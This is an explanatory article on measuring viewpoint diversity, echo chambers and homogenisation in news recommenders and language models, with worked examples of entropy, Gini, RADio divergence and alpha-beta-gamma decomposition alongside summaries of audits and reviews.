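# Measuring Echo Chambers and the Homogenisation of Viewpoints in Recommender Systems and Language Models

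## What echo chambers, filter bubbles and homogenisation are

An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether because of their friends, the sources they choose or an algorithm that sorts their feed. A filter bubble arises specifically when algorithmic selection narrows what a person sees. Homogenisation is a fall in variety across a population or a body of texts. People often use the terms interchangeably, but filter bubbles and homogenisation can occur separately. If a platform showed every user the same twenty posts each morning, it would homogenise its users without putting any of them in a private bubble. Giving each user a different narrow selection of posts, however, could leave the population as varied as before.

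The legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "echo chamber" for the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser popularised "filter bubble" in 2011 (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023, *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*). Pariser wrote of "a unique universe of information" for each person. His book also uses the term for the loss of chance discoveries, for stronger confirmation bias and for how easily stories about sex and power get through (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026, *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*). Researchers who set out to measure filter bubbles have defined them in different ways.

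Language models can also reduce variety. A recommender system selects from existing items, while a language model writes new text, but both show the user only a tiny part of what is possible.

### How a recommender picks what to show

A recommender system chooses which items from a large set to show a user. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed and the YouTube homepage as examples. Large platforms choose in stages. They start with an inventory, which on a social network may be every post from the accounts a user follows (Brookings, *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*). Moderation removes items that break the rules. A fast, rough search then picks candidates. On YouTube, this step cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*.

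Next comes ranking, usually by predicted engagement, meaning the likelihood that this user will click, like, reply or keep watching. On X, the For You feed pools posts from followed accounts with posts from elsewhere, and a model estimates the probability of each kind of engagement. xAI describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. In symbols, for user *u* and post *i*:

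$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

Here *a* runs over the possible actions and $w_a$ is the weight the platform gives each one. These weights strongly affect the ranking. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10 (invented figures). A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply scores 0.11. An irritating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15, so it ranks higher in the feed.

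A last stage reorders the list, for instance to break up a run of posts by one author. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) gives a commercial reason to do this, which is that a less varied feed may engage people more in the short term but spoil the platform for them in the long term. So real recommenders often include a step that works against narrowing, alongside others that promote it.

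The platform keeps retraining the ranking model on what users did, but users can only click on what they see. If an item never reaches a user's feed, the training data for the next version of the model contain no evidence that the user would have liked it. This is one reason Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, insist on separating exposure (what the system shows) from preference (what the user likes or clicks).

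Most measurement in this field is based on a system's outputs. Reading the code would not be enough to determine how a recommender affects the variety of a feed. Brookings put Facebook's news feed model at 12 trillion parameters and recommended looking at what such a model recommends to given users.

### How a language model picks one answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. This drawing is called sampling. Because of it, the same question may get different answers, and the answer a user reads is one draw from a distribution of possible answers.

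Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model draws one. At temperature *T*, the chance of each token becomes proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model is asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and it gives "Yes" a probability of 70% and "No" 30% as the first word of its reply. At *T* = 1, about 30 users in 100 read a reply that starts with "No". At *T* = 0.5 about 16 do, and at *T* = 0.25 only about three do, although the model itself is the same. A related setting, top-p or nucleus sampling, discards the least likely tokens. As AWS's *Request and Response* explains, it ranks the tokens by probability and cuts the list off once their running total reaches a chosen level. With a cut-off of 0.7, no user in this example would read a reply that starts with "No".

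Researchers therefore have to report these settings, but they can no longer always choose them. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value returns an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message showing a similar restriction on temperature. Researchers can measure the variety of such a model's answers only at the setting chosen by the company that made it.

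Training affects the variety of a model's output at least as much as sampling does. A base model has only learned to predict text, much of it written by people who disagree with each other. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, typically by fine-tuning it on example answers, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and rewarding it for good results. Post-training tends to reduce variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models with their official assistant versions on stories that open with "Once upon a time". The assistants' stories varied substantially less in attributes such as location, and larger assistants mostly varied less than smaller ones.

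### Topic, stance and viewpoint

Variety can mean a variety of topics, stances or viewpoints. The driving charge is a topic, and being for or against it is a stance. A viewpoint is a stance together with its reasons or framing. For example, one person supports the charge because it cleans the air, another supports it because it pays for buses, and a third opposes it because it hits low-paid commuters hardest.

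Someone who reads ten posts about the charge, five for and five against, sees a narrow range of topics but a balanced set of stances. Someone who reads ten posts on ten topics, all from supporters of the same party, sees a wide range of topics but one-sided stances. Many measures would score the second person's feed as more varied. The reasons people give can also narrow while both stances survive, as when supporters and opponents argue only about cost. Wang and colleagues call this concentration on a few aspects of an issue tunnel vision.

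Stance also differs from tone. "The air here is filthy and drivers should pay for it" sounds negative but supports charging drivers. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of methods, examines tweets labelled for both stance and sentiment, and reports that only about 35% of those in favour of their target had positive sentiment. A study that infers people's positions from the sentiment of their posts will therefore often get them wrong.

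### From what is available to what people believe

Only some items are available to a system, which shows a few of them to a person. The person opens fewer still, and some of those may change what the person thinks. The range of viewpoints can narrow at any of these steps without narrowing at the next. For example, if a feed is split evenly between two sides but a user opens nine posts from one side for every one from the other, a researcher would find no bubble in the feed but a severe one in the clicks. Neither record would show whether the user's opinions had changed.

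Stray and colleagues describe a loop between what the system shows, what people engage with and what they think, and they criticise most studies for covering only part of it. They give examples of the different ways researchers have measured filter bubbles. One team used a simulation to compute the squared difference between a person's opinion and those of their network neighbours. Another used the share of news-site visits that went to outlets with the opposite slant. A third took the average political slant of the videos YouTube recommended. These measure an opinion gap, a browsing habit and a property of a recommendation list, and there is no reason to expect them to rise and fall together.

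The most systematic attempt to sort this out is the review by Albert and colleagues. They used grounded theory, a method in which the categories come out of the material instead of being fixed in advance. From 116 relevant papers they coded 40, stopping when more papers brought no new concepts, and found that studies tend to follow one of three patterns:

- **Algorithmic exposure.** The researchers look for the bubble in the system's output. Michiels and colleagues (2023), for example, measured the topical and political diversity of the recommendations on two news websites.
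- **Narrowing behaviour.** Here the bubble lies in what people consume. Anwar and colleagues (2024) simulated users and measured how varied their consumption was, both within one user and between users.
- **Reinforced preferences.** The bubble is a change in what people want. Gausen and colleagues (2022) compared four algorithms by their effect on user preferences, in a setting where users also influenced one another.

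Some studies fit more than one pattern. Reinforced preferences come closest to the echo chamber, which Albert and colleagues distinguish from the filter bubble by its cause. They attribute an echo chamber mainly to the user's own choices and a filter bubble mainly to the recommender. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, since the outcome may look the same either way. They also criticise the literature for nearly always treating the algorithm as the main influence, when the interface, the stock of items and the people who run the platform could matter too.

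*A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 129 studies, which disagree about whether echo chambers exist. Their conclusions vary partly with their methods. Studies based on homophily (the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves) and on computational analysis of platform data often find evidence of echo chambers, while surveys and studies of the content people encounter tend not to.

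Both groups may be right. Supporters of one party can follow and repost each other almost exclusively on one platform while still hearing the other side on television or from colleagues. Network data capture the clustering, and a survey about all the media a person uses captures exposure elsewhere. Counting how many studies found echo chambers therefore wouldn't settle the matter, because the count would depend on how many researchers chose each method and where they looked. Hartmann and colleagues name regional, political, cultural and platform-specific biases among the reasons for the lack of consensus. An earlier literature review, *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (Ross Arguedas, Robertson and colleagues, 2022), concluded that echo chambers are much less widespread than commonly assumed and found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis.

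### Embeddings and null baselines

To measure variety in thousands of posts or answers, researchers need a number for how alike two texts are. The usual tool is an embedding: a model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

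Cosine similarity equals 1 when two texts' vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers often report the average distance over all pairs of texts instead, where distance is 1 minus the similarity.

The weak point is the phrase "related meanings", because two passages can share a topic without sharing a stance. *TATA* (2023), a paper on detecting stance, uses a cosine similarity of 0.70 as the threshold for deciding that two passages share a topic. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments either for or against it. With the best of the three models they tried, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. That is not much better than ignoring stance, since a model that did so but matched topics perfectly would have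 an error rate of 50% if every claim had as many supporting as opposing arguments. Further training cut the error to 2% on similar data, but on another test set the share of arguments with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

Viewpoints are even harder to compare. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which introduced a widely used family of embedding models, includes a test on pairs of arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claims and gave the same reasoning. When the test topic was absent from the training data, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings fell by about 7 points.

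*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares answers from Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the checkpoints from each training stage. Across 16 answers to each prompt, the average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to about 0.12 after post-training. The effective number of different answers, meaning how many wholly distinct answers would give the same score, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. But the wording stayed as varied as before or became more varied. On story prompts, the measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a count of distinct phrases alone would have suggested that post-training made the stories more diverse.

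The results were less clear on contested questions. One post-trained version gave answers that were close in embedding distance, but a separate model trained to detect contradictions classified them as contradicting one another on balance, so closeness did not indicate agreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a real plurality of stances or incoherence.

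Any of these numbers also needs a null baseline, the score the measure would give if the effect were absent, which is rarely the obvious value. If people each see ten posts drawn at random from a pool split evenly between left and right, on average 62% of a person's posts will come from whichever side supplied more of them, because small random samples are often uneven. An average of 62% in real ten-post feeds would therefore be no evidence of a filter bubble, even though it is above 50%.

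Some measures include this correction. Cohen's kappa, for example, measures agreement between two people who sort the same items, after allowing for chance. If both label 80% of posts "left", they will agree on 68% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

The choice of baseline partly determines what a study of a recommender system measures. Suppose 70% of the posts in someone's feed lean left. That may be a large tilt compared with everything on the platform. But if 75% of the posts from accounts this person follows lean left, the ranking has made the mix slightly more balanced. Researchers who compare the feed with an even split are measuring the combined effect of the platform's supply of posts, the user's follows and the algorithm.

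## How varied one person's exposure is

Most measures of variety start by sorting the items in a feed into categories. Researchers then work out how many categories appear and how evenly the items spread across them. Take two invented feeds of ten articles each, from a news site with five sections:

| | Politics | Business | Health | Sport | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's feed | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
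| Ben's feed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Whether Ana's or Ben's feed is more varied depends on the measure. Ana sees articles from every section, but more than half her feed is politics. Ben sees no sport or culture, but his articles are spread more evenly over the sections he does see.

### Counts, entropy and the Gini coefficient

The simplest measure is the number of categories in a person's feed, which is five for Ana and three for Ben. It is also the easiest to inflate, because one sports story at the bottom of a feed adds as much to the count as six political stories at the top.

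Shannon entropy takes account of the shares. If $p_i$ is the share of articles in category *i*, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when every article belongs to the same category, and it reaches its maximum, $\log_2 n$ for *n* categories, when all are equally common. Ana's feed has an entropy of 1.77 bits and Ben's has 1.57, so Ana's is still more varied by this measure.

Researchers often divide entropy by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, and the choice of maximum can change who scores higher. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, an audit of a news app, Park (2026) bases the maximum on only the sections each person sees. Ana then scores 0.76 and Ben 0.99, because the two sections Ben never sees don't lower his score. If the maximum is based on all five sections, Ben's score drops to 0.68 and Ana leads again. A paper that reports "normalised entropy" without giving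 the divisor therefore omits important information.

Bits are also hard to picture. Hill numbers, named after the ecologist Mark Hill, turn the shares into an effective number of categories:

$${}^{q}D = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The order *q* controls how much rare categories matter. Order 0 gives the plain count of categories. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is $2^H$, which is 3.4 for Ana and 3.0 for Ben. Order 2 gives $1/\sum p_i^2$, which is 2.5 for Ana and 2.9 for Ben, so Ben's exposure now counts as more varied. The sum $\sum p_i^2$ is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which economists use to measure market concentration. A low order suits someone who worries that readers miss some subjects entirely, while a high order suits someone who worries that one subject crowds out the rest.

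The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i-n-1)\,p_{(i)}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all categories have equal shares and approaches 1 when one category out of many has the whole share, so a lower score means more variety. Across all five sections, Ana scores 0.40 and Ben 0.44. If only the sections he sees are counted, Ben's score falls to 0.07. As with normalised entropy, a researcher has to decide whether to count sections a person never sees.

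### Distances between articles

All of these measures treat any two categories as equally different. Mean pairwise distance, also called intra-list distance, compares the articles directly. For a list of *n* articles it is the average distance over all pairs:

$$\text{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

If the distance between two articles is 1 when they come from different sections and 0 otherwise, Ana's feed scores 0.67 and Ben's 0.73. But Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022) point out in *RADio* that researchers usually compute the distance from the text, using the cosine similarity of word counts or embeddings. The measure may then miss differences in stance, which embeddings often fail to capture.

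The measure can also fail to distinguish between systems. In an extended version of the paper, Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) computed it from word counts for four neural news recommenders, and all four scored between 0.98 and 0.99. Most news articles share few distinctive words, so almost any list looks highly diverse. Only a recommender that picked the most-clicked articles scored noticeably lower, at 0.92.

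Rao's quadratic entropy, after the statistician C. R. Rao, combines shares with distances between categories:

$$Q = \sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

This is the expected distance between two articles drawn at random from the feed, with replacement. If any two different categories are at distance 1, it equals 1 minus the HHI. Suppose a researcher judges that politics, business and health are related, since articles in all three discuss budgets and ministers, and sets the distance between any two of them at 0.4, leaving the other distances unchanged. Ana's feed now scores 0.44 and Ben's 0.26, because everything Ben reads comes from those three categories.

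| Measure | Ana | Ben | More varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories present | 5 | 3 | Ana |
| Effective number, order 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | Ana |
| Effective number, order 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | Ben |
| Normalised entropy, sections present | 0.76 | 0.99 | Ben |
| Gini, all sections (lower is more even) | 0.40 | 0.44 | Ana |
| Gini, sections present | 0.40 | 0.07 | Ben |
| Mean pairwise distance, by section | 0.67 | 0.73 | Ben |
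| Rao's quadratic entropy, related sections closer | 0.44 | 0.26 | Ana |

These results are all valid, but they measure different things. A researcher who computes several measures and reports only one can reach either conclusion.

### Broad and fine categories

Suppose Ana's six political articles are all about the proposed charge for driving into the city centre, and Ben's ten articles are about ten different subjects. Classified by subject, Ana's feed still has five categories and an effective number (order 2) of 2.5, while Ben's has ten categories and an effective number of 10. Ana had the higher count of sections only because the label "politics" did not show how narrow her political news was.

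Counting subcategories instead of categories can also erase a difference between two real recommenders. MIND, a public dataset of reading logs from Microsoft's news service, sorts articles into 20 categories and 257 subcategories. In *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) ran seven news recommenders on it for several simulated rounds and counted the categories in each user's top 20 articles. The LSTUR model averaged 6.1 categories and the Hi-Fi Ark model 4.6, but their subcategory averages were nearly equal, at 10.3 and 10.4. The researchers report that most of the models followed the same trend at both levels.

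There is no natural point at which to stop dividing articles into finer categories. If every article has its own category, every feed counts as perfectly diverse.

The categories have to be stances, not just finer topics, to show whether Ana's six articles support or oppose the charge. The formulas stay the same, but stance labels are much harder to get. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) reports that topic diversity dominates the literature, and missing stance labels are surely part of the reason. *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection* (2025) is an exception. It measured the entropy of recommended Korean news articles across progressive, moderate and conservative positions. It used a language model to predict each article's stance and reordered ten users' recommendations accordingly, which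 raised diversity with only a slight loss of precision. The researchers had to match stances to political sides by hand, because supporting a policy may be progressive on one issue and conservative on another.

### RADio: comparing a feed with a reference

Entropy is highest when all categories have equal shares, so anyone who treats higher entropy as better has already assumed that equal shares are the ideal. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, argue that the ideal should depend on what news is supposed to do for a democracy. They draw on four models described by one of the co-authors, Natali Helberger:

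- **Liberal.** People know best what they need, so news should follow each reader's interests.
- **Participatory.** Citizens have a part to play in public life, so they should learn about the same issues and meet the main views in society in proportion.
- **Deliberative.** Democracy depends on reasoned debate, so competing views should get equal space and a calm tone.
- **Critical.** Existing power relations need challenging, so marginalised voices should get more room, and an emotional tone is welcome.

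The team derived five measures from these models, and the 2022 paper put them into a common form. RADio compares the distribution of some feature in the recommended list, *Q*, with its distribution in a reference, *P*.

| Measure | Feature compared | Reference | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topic, or difficulty of the text | The user's reading history | Liberal: close match on both. Participatory: close match on difficulty, not on topic |
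| Fragmentation | News events | Other users' recommendations | Liberal: high. Participatory and deliberative: low |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | Available articles | Deliberative: low. Participatory: medium. Critical: high |
| Representation | Political viewpoints | Available articles | Participatory: in proportion. Deliberative: equal shares. Critical: inverse shares |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority speakers | Available articles | Participatory: medium. Critical: high |

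Fragmentation compares people with one another, while the other four concern one person's list.

Readers are more likely to see the top of a list than the bottom, so RADio weights each article by 1 divided by its position. If article *i* is in position $r_i$, the weighted share of category *x* is

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in x} 1/r_i}{\sum_i 1/r_i}$$

Under this steep discount, the first article counts ten times as much as the tenth. Suppose Ana's six articles on the driving charge fill the top six places, with four in favour and two against. The two opposing articles get 15% of the six articles' total weight if they are in fifth and sixth place, and 61% if they are in first and second. An unweighted measure would give both lists the same score.

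RADio then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the reference and the weighted shares and takes its square root:

$$D = \sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12\sum_x Q^*(x)\log_2\frac{Q^*(x)}{M(x)}}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q^*)$$

The result is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have no category in common.

The formula is sound, but the data are rougher. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues applied RADio to MIND, they had no labels for viewpoints, so they measured Representation by the politicians and parties each article mentioned. An article attacking a party therefore counts towards that party's share. For Alternative voices, they treated a named person as a minority voice if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. That rule would include most shopkeepers and schoolteachers, whatever group they belong to. The 2024 version acknowledges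 that this is a large oversimplification. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) instead uses media frames, the angles from which articles present an issue, which are closer to viewpoints than party names are.

The MIND scores also need to be compared with a random baseline. On Representation, the four neural recommenders diverged from the available articles by 0.12 to 0.14, and a random selection diverged by 0.26. A random selection has no political leaning, so its higher score can't be a sign of one. On Calibration by topic, where a higher score means a poorer match with readers' histories, the neural recommenders scored 0.57 to 0.58 and random selection scored 0.66. Most of the divergence would therefore be there whatever the recommender did.

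A more basic problem is that divergence measures how far a feed's mix is from the reference, but not in which direction. Suppose 80% of the site's articles on the driving charge support it. Ignoring rank, Ana's mix of four to two has a divergence of 0.13, while a feed with no opposing articles has a divergence of 0.33. An editor who followed the critical model and looked for high divergence would prefer the feed that leaves out the minority view. The 2020 paper has a better method, which is to invert the reference (to 20% in favour) and aim for a divergence of zero. The 2022 paper also lists inverse shares as the goal, but its worked example for the critical model calls for a high score. By that standard the random recommender does best, a conclusion the researchers don't accept.

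The formula also doesn't account for how similar the categories are. Replacing one left-wing party with another counts as much as replacing it with a far-right party. Rao's quadratic entropy can account for similarity, but it requires a distance between each pair of categories.

### Calibration and one-sided tastes

Of the five measures, calibration has the longest history in research on recommender systems. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, traces the term to a 2018 paper by Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix. In Steck's example, a person who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films should get recommendations that are about 70% romance and 30% action.

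An algorithm optimised only for accuracy may recommend nothing but romance to someone who usually wants romance but sometimes wants action. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) explains that romance is the better choice for every place on the list if the goal is to maximise the total value of all the films. But a person who will watch only one film needs just one good option. Once the list has several romances, another adds little, while an action film helps on the evenings when the person wants action. In the paper's example, the best list for this viewer includes each genre in proportion to the viewer's tastes.

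Platforms can calibrate a list after the main ranking. The usual method takes perhaps the 100 highest-ranked candidates and chooses a final list that balances predicted relevance against the distance from the user's past mix. Steck measured that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_g p(g)\,\log_2\frac{p(g)}{\tilde q(g)}$$

Here *p* is the past mix of genres and $\tilde q$ is the mix in the list, with a little of *p* blended in to avoid dividing by zero. With a 1% blend, a list of ten romances scores 1.64 for Steck's viewer, and a list of seven romances and three action films scores 0.

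This is a sensible goal for films, but for news it means that a reader who has only opened articles in favour of the driving charge gets a perfectly calibrated feed when every article on the charge is in favour. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach acknowledge that calibration can reduce diversity for someone with a single past interest. A good calibration score therefore can't show that a filter bubble is absent, and a feed that scores well for a one-sided reader is close to being one. The liberal model accepts this outcome because the reader chose those articles, though only from what was on offer.

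### Which reference is right?

The same feed can pass or fail depending on the reference. Ana's six articles on the driving charge are 67% in favour. Suppose that 80% of the site's articles on the charge support it, that 40% of the public does, and that Ana's past reading on the subject was two to one in favour. Without rank weighting, the divergences are:

| Reference | In favour | Divergence | Verdict on Ana's feed |
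|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.14 | Too many supporters |
| Articles on the site | 80% | 0.13 | Too few supporters |
| Inverse of the site's shares | 20% | 0.41 | Far too many supporters |
| Public opinion | 40% | 0.23 | Too many supporters |
| Ana's past reading | 67% | 0 | Perfect match |

The scores for equal shares and for the site's articles are almost the same, yet they call for opposite corrections.

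Each reference has drawbacks. Equal shares give a fringe position as much space as a popular one, and they depend on how someone divides up the debate. If an editor adds a third position, such as charging only lorries, the fair share for supporters of the full charge falls from a half to a third. Using public opinion requires a survey on every issue and leaves little room for arguments that few people have heard yet. Public opinion also differs between countries. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) describes an important but rarely explicit assumption that the right range of perspectives may depend on the groups in a society.

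The shares in the catalogue are the easiest reference to obtain, and the right one for measuring what the recommender did with the articles it had. But they can't reveal a slant in the newsroom. Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2024) note that RADio will not detect a skew already present in the reference. They suggest using the output of competitors or state-funded media, or the distribution of parties in government, as the reference. Researchers need at least two references to judge both the algorithm and the newsroom.

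The older measures also need a suitable target. *D-RDW* (2025) presents a news recommender designed for diversity and scores Gini and list distance against the best values possible under a chosen target mix, rather than the usual ideals of 0 and 1.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) audited YouTube in France in the months before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. They sent automated browsers with no viewing history to YouTube's national news section and recorded 1.31 million recommendations over more than 12,000 sessions. Among recommendations of videos from political figures with a party label, 444,116 were for the far left and 150,927 for the far right, compared with 643 for the centre, 480 for the moderate left and 292 for the moderate right.

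Those totals should be treated with caution, because they add up to more than the paper's counts for all the YouTube-native channels from which the researchers drew the political figures. Still, no plausible correction would make the mix even. It is extremely lopsided compared with equal shares, and also compared with how people voted, since the centrist Emmanuel Macron won the election. Nobody knows whether it is lopsided compared with the supply of videos. If politicians at the extremes posted far more, and mainstream politicians mostly appeared on television channels, which the study counted separately, the recommender may have added little to the imbalance. Figeac and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their design whether the pattern reflects the supply or amplifies it, though they also call it a structural bias in the recommendation system. Their data support the description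 of what YouTube showed, but do not yet support the claim of structural bias.

### A news app in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Park, who analysed logs from a mobile news app from January to June 2026. The logs cover 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. With all users pooled, the normalised entropy of article categories was 0.84 in the recommendations and 0.54 in the clicks. The largest category took 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks. This suggests that the app offered a varied mix of articles and readers chose a narrower one.

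Much of that gap arises because people receive many more recommendations than they click on, and small samples are uneven by chance. If ten articles come at random from five equally common sections, their HHI will average 0.28, the equivalent of about 3.6 equal sections instead of five. Park corrected for this by repeatedly sampling each user's recommendations, drawing as many articles as the user had clicked. The average gap in entropy per user was 0.29 before the correction. Afterwards, it was 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

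The HHI gave a different result. Among 251 users with enough data on both recommendations and clicks, clicks were still more concentrated than an equal number of recommendations, with an HHI 0.08 higher. The form of entropy Park used may explain part of the difference. It adjusts for the number of categories present, so a reader who splits a few clicks evenly between two sections gets a perfect score, as Ben nearly did. The HHI doesn't make this adjustment, so it is better evidence here. Exposure probably did narrow between recommendations and clicks, but far less than the raw figures suggest.

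Park was mostly comparing two separate streams of articles, one from the recommender and one that readers reached by other routes. Nearly two thirds of clicks came through headline modules, and only 11.3% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in the same day's recommendation list, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. So the results don't mean that readers picked narrowly from what the recommender offered.

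*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports a live test in which readers with personalised recommendations explored a broader range of articles per day than a control group. Both the recommendations and the clicks included less popular articles, though the overall effect on popularity was small. A reader of less popular articles may still see only one side of each argument. Park's data can't show whether this happens in the news app either, because its articles have labels for category and publisher but not for stance.

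## Narrow for each person, or alike across people

Suppose an audit of a news app finds that every reader sees only one viewpoint on the driving charge. This could mean homogenisation, if they all see the same viewpoint, or separate echo chambers, if different readers see different ones. Each reader's diversity score is the lowest possible in both cases, so the audit also has to compare readers with one another to distinguish the two.

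### Alpha, beta and gamma

Ecologists have the same problem with islands. Each island may have only a few species of bird, yet the whole group will have many if the species differ from one island to the next. In 1960 the ecologist Robert Whittaker named three quantities, alpha, beta and gamma diversity. The mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes alpha diversity as the average diversity within each community, beta diversity as the variation between communities, and gamma diversity as the diversity of the whole, ignoring how it divides into communities.

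In research on media, people take the place of islands and viewpoints take the place of species. Alpha is then within-person diversity, beta is between-person difference and gamma is population diversity. (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, use the same three scales with language models in place of people.)

Whittaker left beta without an exact definition, and ecologists have since proposed many. With entropy, the three quantities fit together exactly. Pool everything that everyone saw and draw one item at random. Let *V* be its viewpoint and *U* the person who saw it. Then

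$$H(V) = H(V \mid U) + I(U;V)$$

Here $H(V)$ is gamma, the entropy of the pooled mix. $H(V \mid U)$ is alpha, the average entropy of individual people's mixes, with each person weighted by their share of the pool. $I(U;V)$ is beta, the mutual information between person and viewpoint.

Mutual information is how much you learn about an item's viewpoint from knowing who saw it. Before you hear the name, your uncertainty about the viewpoint is $H(V)$. Afterwards it is $H(V \mid U)$ on average, and mutual information is the difference. It also works the other way round, as the amount that a viewpoint tells you about who saw it. If everyone has the same mix, the name is no help and mutual information is zero. Written out in full, it is

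$$I(U;V) = \sum_u p(u) \sum_v p(v \mid u)\,\log_2\frac{p(v \mid u)}{p(v)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Steck used for calibration, but it compares a person's mix with the population's instead of with that person's past. It measures how unusual each person's exposure is, and mutual information is the average of this measure across people.

### Four people and four viewpoints

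Suppose Cara and Dan join Ana and Ben, and there are four viewpoints on the driving charge. Two are in favour (it cleans the air, it pays for buses) and two are against (it hits low-paid commuters, it drives customers away from shops). All four people see the same number of posts.

| What they see | $H(V)$ | $H(V \mid U)$ | $I(U;V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees all four viewpoints equally | 2 | 2 | 0 |
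| Each person sees one, different from the others' | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone sees the same one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben see both arguments in favour, Cara and Dan both against | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When each person sees a different viewpoint, the pool contains four equally common viewpoints, so its entropy $H(V)$ is 2 bits. Each person's feed has no variety, so $H(V \mid U)$ is 0. Knowing who the person is therefore determines the viewpoint, and the mutual information is the full 2 bits.

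The average within-person score alone can't distinguish these four separate bubbles from total uniformity, because it is 0 in both cases. Population diversity alone can't distinguish the separate bubbles from the case where everyone sees everything, because it is 2 bits in both. Mutual information alone can't distinguish everyone seeing everything from everyone seeing the same single viewpoint, because it is 0 in both. Researchers need two of the three numbers, from which they can calculate the third.

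Converting the entropies to effective numbers turns the sum into a product, so gamma equals alpha times beta. *Entropy and Diversity* describes beta as the "effective number of isolated subcommunities", which here means the effective number of separate audiences rather than the number of people. It is 4 for the four separate bubbles, 2 when supporters and opponents see different arguments, and 1 when everyone has the same mix. Ana and Ben have identical feeds in the last row of the table, so merging them into one person would change none of the three quantities.

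The book also proves that alpha and beta can vary independently, but the proof allows any number of species. If a researcher sorts posts into only four viewpoints, alpha times beta can't exceed 4, and people who see all four can't differ in which ones they see. A short list of viewpoints can therefore make differences between people look small.

### Which claim is about which term

| Claim | Term | Evidence for it |
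|---|---|---|
| "People live in bubbles" | $I(U;V)$ | High, with low $H(V \mid U)$ |
| "Everyone now thinks alike" | $H(V)$, for the viewpoints people hold | Falling |
| "My feed shows me only one side" | Entropy of one person's mix | Low |
| "We no longer follow the same news" | $I(U;V)$, for news stories | Rising |
| "Recommendations broaden people's horizons" | $H(V \mid U)$ | Rising |

Critics of social media sometimes make the first two claims together. Both can be partly true, but they cannot both be fully true, because $I(U;V)$ cannot exceed $H(V)$. If only one viewpoint survives in a population, $H(V)$ is zero and there are no separate bubbles.

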